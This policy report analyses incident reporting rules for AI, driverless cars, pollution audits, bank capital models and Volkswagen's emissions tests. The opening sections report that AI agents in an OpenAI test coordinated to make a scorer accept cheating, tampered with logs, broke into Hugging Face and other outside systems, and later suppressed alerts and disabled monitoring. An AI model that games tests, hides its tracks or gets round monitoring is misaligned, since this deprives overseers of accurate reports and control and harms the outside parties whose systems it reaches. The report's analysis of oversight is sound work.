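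On the same day, two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and studying events between 26 June and 13 July. They found that the agents had coordinated over several days to make the scoring program accept cheating, and had tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI gave them fuller records in mid-August, after they had pointed out gaps in an earlier set. They report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

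According to Mission Local, their agreement with OpenAI also barred them from examining how effective the company's safeguards were, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. The period they studied also excluded the activity OpenAI had detected in May. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those 18 days, but it cannot settle whether OpenAI should have recognised and disclosed the problem sooner.

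### Applying the definitions to the same event

At a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public facts clearly support him on three of the law's four clauses. No deaths or injuries are known, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition also requires harm on a catastrophic scale.

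The clause on deception is less clear. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to get around its controls. KQED describes it more broadly, writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and according to KQED, the models "were told to hack", but not to leave their environment or break into another company. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply to tampering with logs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not to subvert the company's monitoring, and that cheating on a test does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

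The law would also apply only if at least one of the models was above its compute threshold. Outsiders could not determine this without OpenAI's figures. If every model in the test was below the threshold, SB 53 encouraged OpenAI to report but did not require it to.

The reporting deadline also depends on when the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered it when it received the alert on 27 June, a report would have been due by 12 July, before the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If OpenAI discovered it on 21 July, the day of its announcement, the report would have been due by 5 August. A company that monitors its agents less closely will discover fewer incidents, and discover them later, so this deadline gives it little reason to monitor them more closely. However, the law separately requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents.

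A later discovery may fit the clause on deception better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The discovery did not come from a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exclusion. It would still have had to judge whether the agents had used deception and whether their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

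New York's amended law would raise nearly the same questions, with 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but it was not in force in July. The version the legislature first passed would probably have required a report. It covered a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

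In the EU, the answer depends on which text applies. An attack on another company's servers fits easily into the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Act's own definition, someone would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. The theft of personal data might qualify, but in July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

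OpenAI could also rely on the Act's research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before the developer places it on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the companies' tests, The Next Web reported in October. The wording supports this argument, at least for the unreleased model. It would also make little sense to regulate every laboratory experiment like a product.

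This argument has three difficulties. First, if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, testing it no longer counted as testing before release. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could fairly answer that it never planned such a test. Third, under an explanatory recital of the Act, developers should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". If the exemption covered all development before release, part of that recital would have no effect. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it. Even if the exemption applied, it would not excuse a breach of data protection law, because the Act leaves other EU laws in force during research.

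### Lawsuits and inquiries

Officials have acted without an agreed definition. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He alleges that its practices are a public nuisance under state law, and he wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. His announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), calls the company's tests "unsafe experiments".

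Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power does not know how many incidents there were.

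OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and shared information constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet decided the case.

Attorneys general from several other states have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they say that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI describes an internal test. The choice of word may matter in court because many duties under AI laws begin when a developer releases a model.

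By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly before the end of the month. If it does, it will have to explain which duty the companies breached, and the research exemption will become a practical question.

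The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be expensive and could change how it designs its models. The agency is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need to decide whether an event was a critical safety incident. It is asking about incidents that the reporting laws may never have covered.

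### Counting incidents without knowing the uses

Even with a settled definition of an incident, someone must decide where one ends and the next begins. The events of July could count as one incident, because the agents shared a message board and a purpose. They could also count as at least three, one for each outside party whose systems the agents reached, or as about 700, one for each agent that joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates of the incident, 7–13 July, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adopts that period when describing the message board. A company that groups events broadly will report fewer incidents than one that splits them up.

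A count of reports is also a poor measure of safety without the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports in one year, from 10 million uses of a company's models, and 40 the next year, from 40 million uses. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen from two per million uses to one. A regulator that sees only the reports would conclude that the models had become more dangerous, and only the company could correct the mistake, because no one else knows the number of uses.

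The company can also affect the count by how much it detects and reports. If U is the number of uses, r the number of incidents per use and s the share of incidents that the company reports, then

reports = U × r × s.

If the company in the example reported every incident in the first year but only a quarter in the second, there were 160 incidents in the second year, and the true rate doubled to four per million uses while the reported rate halved. If it instead reported a quarter in the first year and all of them in the second, the true rate fell from eight per million to one. In both cases, the regulator would receive 20 reports in the first year and 40 in the second.

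The company may also choose what to count as a use. Santoro gives the example of hospitals, where one patient's stay can trigger hundreds of AI outputs. If ten patients out of 1,000 come to harm and each stay involves 200 outputs, the rate is one in 100 stays or one in 20,000 outputs. For agents, a total that includes short chats could hide most of the danger. If 38 of the 40 incidents occurred in one million long tasks by agents, the rate for those tasks was 38 per million, although the overall rate was one per million. Driverless cars are an exception, in Santoro's view, because regulators can count the miles. Internal tests like OpenAI's have no customers, so the denominator would have to be test runs or hours of agent activity, which appear only in the company's logs.

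The first official figures will not solve this problem. The emergency office's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's public list shows none filed so far (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). By law, the report need only give anonymised and aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed, without usage figures. Readers could not calculate a company's incident rate from this even if they knew how much people used its models. CalMatters (2025) notes that the individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and that officials may redact them to protect trade secrets before sharing them with the legislature and the governor. The AI Act does not require the European Commission to publish a count of incidents involving general-purpose models, and the Commission does not appear to have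 published one.

If California's report shows no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred, none met the definition, or companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Too many reports, or too few

Broadening the definition, the obvious remedy, could produce more reports than a regulator can handle. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 includes an attempt to get around a control, a law covering every attempt would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would describe harmless failures that the company had already stopped. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every security incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the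 Carnegie Endowment that generally supports the law, lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California must make early. It also says the state should make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

Companies may also stop disclosing failures if every disclosure leads to a lawsuit. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures as of July. They are now the two companies facing the European Commission's inquiries. Other developers may have had similar failures without disclosing them. This is a serious objection, but the Hugging Face case is a weak example of candour, because the victim had announced the breach five days before OpenAI explained its role, and OpenAI could not safely stay silent once another company had the evidence.

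Both problems are easier to manage if the law separates the duty to report from punishment for what the report contains. A regulator could keep prompt reports confidential and heavily fine companies that fail to report. It could accept monthly totals for attempts that a company blocked, along with the number of tasks, and ask for full reports only on events with effects outside the company. The trigger for a full report could be simple, such as a model gaining access to someone else's computer without permission. That trigger would have covered the breach at Hugging Face and the access to Modal's customer, whatever the purpose of the test, and OpenAI would not have had to decide whether either event demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

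## Disengagements and crashes of driverless cars

For about a decade, California monitored driverless-car testing through events that the companies themselves identified. Every company with a testing permit had to report each year how many miles its cars had driven and how often a person or the system had switched off automated control, which is called a disengagement. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in April 2026. The last reports cover more than nine million test miles, according to the DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million* (2026). The old reports are still useful because one company changed its counting rule partway through a year, and the public figures show the effect.

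### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered deactivations that occurred either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.

In the second situation, the company has to judge what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Suppose a cyclist swerves towards a test car and the driver brakes. The company can replay the event in a simulator without the braking. If the simulated car stops in time, the company may decide that safety did not require the takeover and leave it out. The Robot Report mentions such simulations as one reason the figures are tricky, since each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. Leaving out a needless takeover is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the simulator.

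The DMV could easily see whether a company had filed a report. It said it was suspending the permit of Pegasus Technology Holdings, which had failed to file for 2023. It would have found it much harder to detect that a filed report left out half the events.

### Apple's two rates

Apple's test cars drove almost 80,000 miles in California in 2018, according to Fortune (2021). 9to5Mac reported a rate of 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles that year, or one every 1.1 miles. At that rate, the cars would have had roughly 70,000 disengagements.

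Apple explained the figure in a letter to the DMV. AppleInsider's *Apple's self driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* reports that Apple called its disclosures up to June 2018 "over-inclusive". From July, Apple disclosed only "Important Disengagements", which it defined as those that "might have resulted in a safety-related event" or a traffic violation. Under this definition, Apple had one disengagement every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019).

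Over 10,000 miles, the first rate gives 8,717 disengagements and the second gives five. At the second rate, Apple would have reported about 40 events for the whole year instead of about 70,000.

The rule probably made an even bigger difference than this. If Apple listed only important events after June, as its letter indicates, then almost all the events in the yearly average were counted under the old rule, while the miles came from both periods. If half the miles came after June, for example, the old rule alone would give one disengagement every 0.57 miles. Apple's software may also have improved during the year, but it is very unlikely to have improved by a factor of a thousand.

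Neither count was false. AutoFreaks' *Apple explains disengagement report in a letter to the DMV* quotes the letter, in which Apple's Jaime Waydo called the company's approach "conservative because our system is not yet designed to operate in all conditions". Apple told its drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its current abilities. Counting every such takeover makes a careful tester look bad. But Apple described its method of identifying important events in an attachment that was not published with the letter, so readers could not apply the method themselves.

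Apple's later figures are also hard to interpret. It reported a disengagement every 2,005 miles in late 2018 and every 118 miles in 2019, which would mean that its cars had become 17 times worse. The 2020 figure was one every 145 miles, which Fortune took as a sign of better technology. In 2021 Apple reported 662 disengagements in 13,272 miles, or one every 20, according to TechYes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*. Apple may have changed its rule again, its routes or its software, but the totals do not show which.

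### Ranking companies by disengagements

The robotaxi company Waymo (2019) announced one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, half the previous year's rate, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". By Apple's yearly figure, Waymo's cars went about 10,000 times as far between disengagements as Apple's, but only 5.5 times as far by Apple's count of important events. The size of Waymo's lead depends almost entirely on which disengagements Apple counts.

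Apple criticised disengagement reports in 2017, before its own poor figures appeared. It argued that the public needed "transparent and intuitive data" on safety and that the reports did not provide it.

People kept using the reports to judge companies until the end. In 2026, Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, noted that Nuro had reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, compared with 103 in 210,544 miles the year before. Its average distance between disengagements had fallen from 2,044 miles to 646. The group's spokesperson said this "isn't exactly a vote of confidence" in the robotaxi service Nuro was planning with Uber and Lucid. Comparing a company with its own past is fairer than comparing it with a rival, but only if the company kept the same counting rule and the same kind of testing. A company that moves its tests to harder streets can have more disengagements even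 as its software improves.

Companies could also improve their rate in undesirable ways without misreporting anything. They could drive more easy miles or tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous, and the annual totals would not reveal it.

### Tesla and the driver-assistance classification

Whether a company had to report depended on how it classified its system. Engineers classify automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a person supervises constantly. A Level 3 system can do all the driving in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its permitted area and conditions. California's testing rules apply to Level 3 and above.

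Tesla treated its "Full Self-Driving" software as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, and the DMV initially decided not to regulate it as autonomous. So Tesla's customers could try out unfinished versions on public roads without adding to the disengagement reports. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth straight year, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly said that a driverless service there was months away.

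The classification can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a person who must supervise the car at all times is its driver, so taking over is part of normal use. But a safety driver in a Level 4 prototype does much the same thing, and the company testing that car had to report. The two cases differ mainly in what the company says the system is for.

Critics also worried that Tesla relied on untrained customers, and by early 2022 the California DMV said it was "revisiting" its decision. The DMV's 2026 rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, cover any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. Musk's promises of a driverless service could therefore become evidence of Tesla's goal. The new definition lets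 the DMV consider more than the company's own label, but it does not automatically cover customers' cars.

### The federal crash reports

What counts as a crash is less open to interpretation than what counts as a disengagement. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, ordered 108 companies in June 2021 to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order also covers Level 2 systems, so it applies to Tesla.

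The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash-reporting order counts a crash if the driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. A company therefore cannot exclude a crash because its software handed control to the driver a second before impact.

In April 2025 the agency replaced the order with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which has these triggers:

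| Deadline | Level 3 and above | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after notice | Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | The same, except for towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, or any damage if the car was the only vehicle or struck something | No report |

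The amendment ended a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold, which removes many trivial reports but requires the company to estimate the damage. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the change did not meaningfully address underreporting.

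The order gives companies less discretion over the deadline than California's AI law does. The five days start when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts. Failing to report fully and truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

Even so, companies have filed incomplete reports. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise the following year because the company had not fully reported the crash, a failure that was not caused by an unclear definition.

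The public also sees less than the regulator. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These items would best help an outsider work out why a crash happened. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found redactions in nearly all the written accounts they examined, some of which companies had blacked out completely.

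The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so its crash counts lack a denominator, as AI incident reports do. Only Waymo regularly publishes enough driverless mileage to calculate a crash rate. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, NHTSA said in 2025 that it would consider requiring companies to report fleet size and miles. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues still found no national requirement.

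### Waymo's crash rate and the human baseline

Comparing a robotaxi's safety with a person's requires choosing which human crashes to count. In 2023 Waymo published a study that reported 0.41 incidents per million miles for its cars, 85% below a human benchmark of 2.78. Waymo's own researchers set the benchmark. TechYes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023) explains that the researchers had to deal with differences in driving conditions and with minor crashes that people don't report.

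The second adjustment can make a large difference. By one estimate, more than half of crashes in the United States went unreported to the police in 2019. Suppose a robotaxi fleet reports three crashes per million miles, including minor ones, and police records show four for human drivers. The fleet's rate is 25% lower. If analysts assume that people report only half their crashes, the human rate becomes eight and the fleet's is 62.5% lower. Teoh and colleagues consider such an adjustment reasonable, but it assumes that the crashes people do not report are similar to the minor ones that robotaxi companies do.

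Their own study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, instead left the human figure unchanged and removed minor crashes from the companies' reports. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents because companies had filed duplicates and updates. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then read the company's account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

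Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

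Outsiders can check much of this. The crash records are public apart from the redactions, and the human figures come from state police data and federal traffic estimates. The figure of 50 million miles comes from Waymo, but an error there is unlikely to explain the result. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human one only if the 64 crashes had happened in about 16 million miles, which would mean the company had reported about three times its true mileage.

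The researchers' judgement about severity matters more, because they set aside 577 incidents from all the companies as too minor. They tried to be cautious and counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis. Two of the three had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and others, so they have some connection to the company. But the general finding is fairly strong, because earlier studies with different methods found reductions of 55% and 64%.

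The study's result applies only to Waymo. The researchers counted 50 crashes by Cruise's vehicles that a person would probably have reported, but they could not calculate a rate without the mileage. The study period also covers a small part of Waymo's driving, which had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. None of the miles in the study were on freeways. About half the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which partly explains why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

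Crash rates also leave out other dangers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) points out that the study does not cover cars passing stopped school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data.

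In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A fleet can crash less often than human drivers do and still have a dangerous fault in one kind of situation, such as construction zones.

### What replaced disengagement reports

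California's new rules replace the annual disengagement report with several narrower measures. Companies that test with a safety driver must report system failures every month, and those that test without one must report each time a car becomes immobilised. Both must report hard braking and the miles driven in autonomous mode. The DMV supplies standard templates that define each item and its unit. Reports of immobilised cars must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, so they would include an incident like the one in Austin if it happened during testing in California.

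In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the change, the California DMV agreed with companies' argument that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and were the measure least directly connected to safety. Its explanation relies on this argument rather than on a comparison of disengagement rates with crash rates, which would have been difficult while every company used its own rule for counting disengagements.

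The DMV also writes that the old rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary ones. The regulation's wording was narrower, covering only failures and takeovers required for safety. If the regulator read the definition that broadly, both Apple's 70,000 events and the much shorter list under its later rule were natural results.

The new rule defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every such failure that leads a test driver to take over, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened otherwise. A company would therefore have to report the takeover in the cyclist example if a malfunction led to it. But if the software worked as its developers intended and made a bad decision, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The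 old rule would have covered that takeover if safety required it.

The braking measure leaves much less to interpretation. A company must report any braking that cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car's sensors can record all of this. The count will include some sensible emergency stops. A company could reduce the count by making its cars brake more gently, which would be dangerous if they stopped too late.

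The DMV can check a company's report of a system failure by requesting sensor data from the 30 seconds before the failure. To find events the company left out, it can ask for a list of all incidents of a particular type. It does not have to wait for the company to report a problem, since its grounds for asking include a police notice or a credible report from the public.

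## Evidence from banks, car emissions and factory pollution

AI reporting laws are too new to show which checks on a company's figures work. Three older cases offer better evidence: a randomised trial of pollution auditing in India, German records comparing banks' forecasts with what their borrowers later did, and road tests of diesel cars in the United States. In each case, officials had set the unit, but the figures they received were still misleading.

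### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Neither the plant nor the auditor had any say over the legal limits or the format of the report. As safeguards, the rules let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

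*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Auditors known for leniency could also expect more work.

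The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss the auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
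3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

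Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. For particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks put only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors were making up figures, because if the plants had kept their emissions just under the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

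Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

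A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

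Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, which were to issue a closure notice or cut off the electricity, on a plant that was less than 50% over the limit. It imposed them in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate figures therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to expect a severe penalty.

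Every plant in the new system got all the parts of the package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonuses, because the pollution auditors reported rose sharply just as the bonuses began. However, the bonuses began everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

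About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in the first year of the trial, and the new system did not significantly change that. Plants also knew when the auditor would come, so they could run their cleaning equipment harder that day. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

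### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly money from shareholders and past profits, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. The amount of capital a bank needs depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, introduced this system in 1988 with fixed weights for broad categories of loan. Within a category, a risky loan needed no more capital than a safe one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer it.

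The revised Basel II agreement took effect in Germany in 2007 and allowed banks to use their own models. For each company it lent to, a bank estimated the probability of default within the next year, and an official formula converted this estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors therefore defined the quantity and the formula, while each bank chose how to estimate the quantity and did the calculation. Supervisors had to approve every model first, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Checking the models was a large task because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

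Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with actual default rates. They studied the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach, using central bank records from 2008 to 2012. For corporate loans under the new approach, the banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. The researchers calculated that using the actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

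The financial crisis probably does not explain the error, even though the models relied on data from better years. The banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages and also had to report estimates for the loans still waiting. Those estimates did not affect the capital requirement, and they were not too low. The banks predicted an average default rate of 2.6% for the waiting loans, and the actual rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%.

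Some companies had loans from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower if it determined the bank's capital requirement. So if the bank whose capital requirement didn't depend on the estimate put the risk at 1%, the other bank would typically report between 0.71% and 0.78%.

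The gap was wider at banks that had more to gain from a low estimate, such as those short of capital. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9% on the others. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from other records, but they take the difference as a sign that the banks knew the loans were risky.

The banks' models became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them, an effect Behn and colleagues compare to Goodhart's law. They say their paper is not about outright fraud, and this was not straightforward false reporting. The banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a loan moved to the new approach, and the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. A supervisor who checked whether a bank had run its approved model correctly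 might have found nothing wrong.

### A floor under the banks' figures

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank could gain from its own models. Under the rule set out in the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of the figure from the standard approach, in which supervisors set the weights. If I is the total from the bank's models and S is the total from the standard approach, the bank must use

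max(I, 0.725 × S).

Suppose the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The floor requires the bank to use €72.5 billion. The bank needs at least 6% of that amount in higher-quality capital, called Tier 1, so the floor raises its minimum from €3.6 billion to €4.35 billion. Under the standard approach alone, it would need €6 billion. If the bank then adjusts its models to give €50 billion, its minimum stays at €4.35 billion. But a bank whose models give €90 billion can still cut its minimum by €0.9 billion by lowering that figure to €75 billion.

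The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each type of loan. If the bank has two groups of loans, each worth €50 billion under the standard approach, its models could halve the figure for one and leave the other unchanged. The total would be €75 billion, so the floor would have no effect even if the halved figure was far too low.

The floor might also have missed much of the problem in Germany. The average risk weight in that study was 49.0% for loans under the banks' own models and 61.6% for the same banks' loans under the standard approach. The first figure is about 80% of the second, which is above the floor. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans and the Committee has since revised the standard approach. Still, it suggests that a bank could have underestimated its risk by the study's average amount without reaching the floor.

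The Committee therefore added other limits alongside the floor. It set minimum values for some of the estimates that go into the models, removed the most flexible modelling option for loans to large companies and other banks, and banned models altogether for shareholdings. A separate rule requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe the bank believes them to be.

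There is little evidence yet on what the floor has achieved. The Basel Committee planned to phase it in between 2022 and 2027, but the EU will not apply it in full until 2033. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reports that the full floor would raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by about €500 billion, or 8% on average. This forecast does not show that the banks' own figures will become more accurate, only how much the floor will add to them. The floor gives a bank below it less reason to underestimate its risk, without otherwise rewarding accurate estimates.

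The floor may not survive in its present form. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the United States has rejected it, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions. European banks can now argue that the full floor would put them at a disadvantage against American competitors. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) examines one option, which is to make the EU's temporary relief permanent.

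### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Carmakers had far less freedom over measurement than banks did. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a limit on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health, and specified how to test for them. In the test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. It detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test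 procedure", according to the EPA's explanation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

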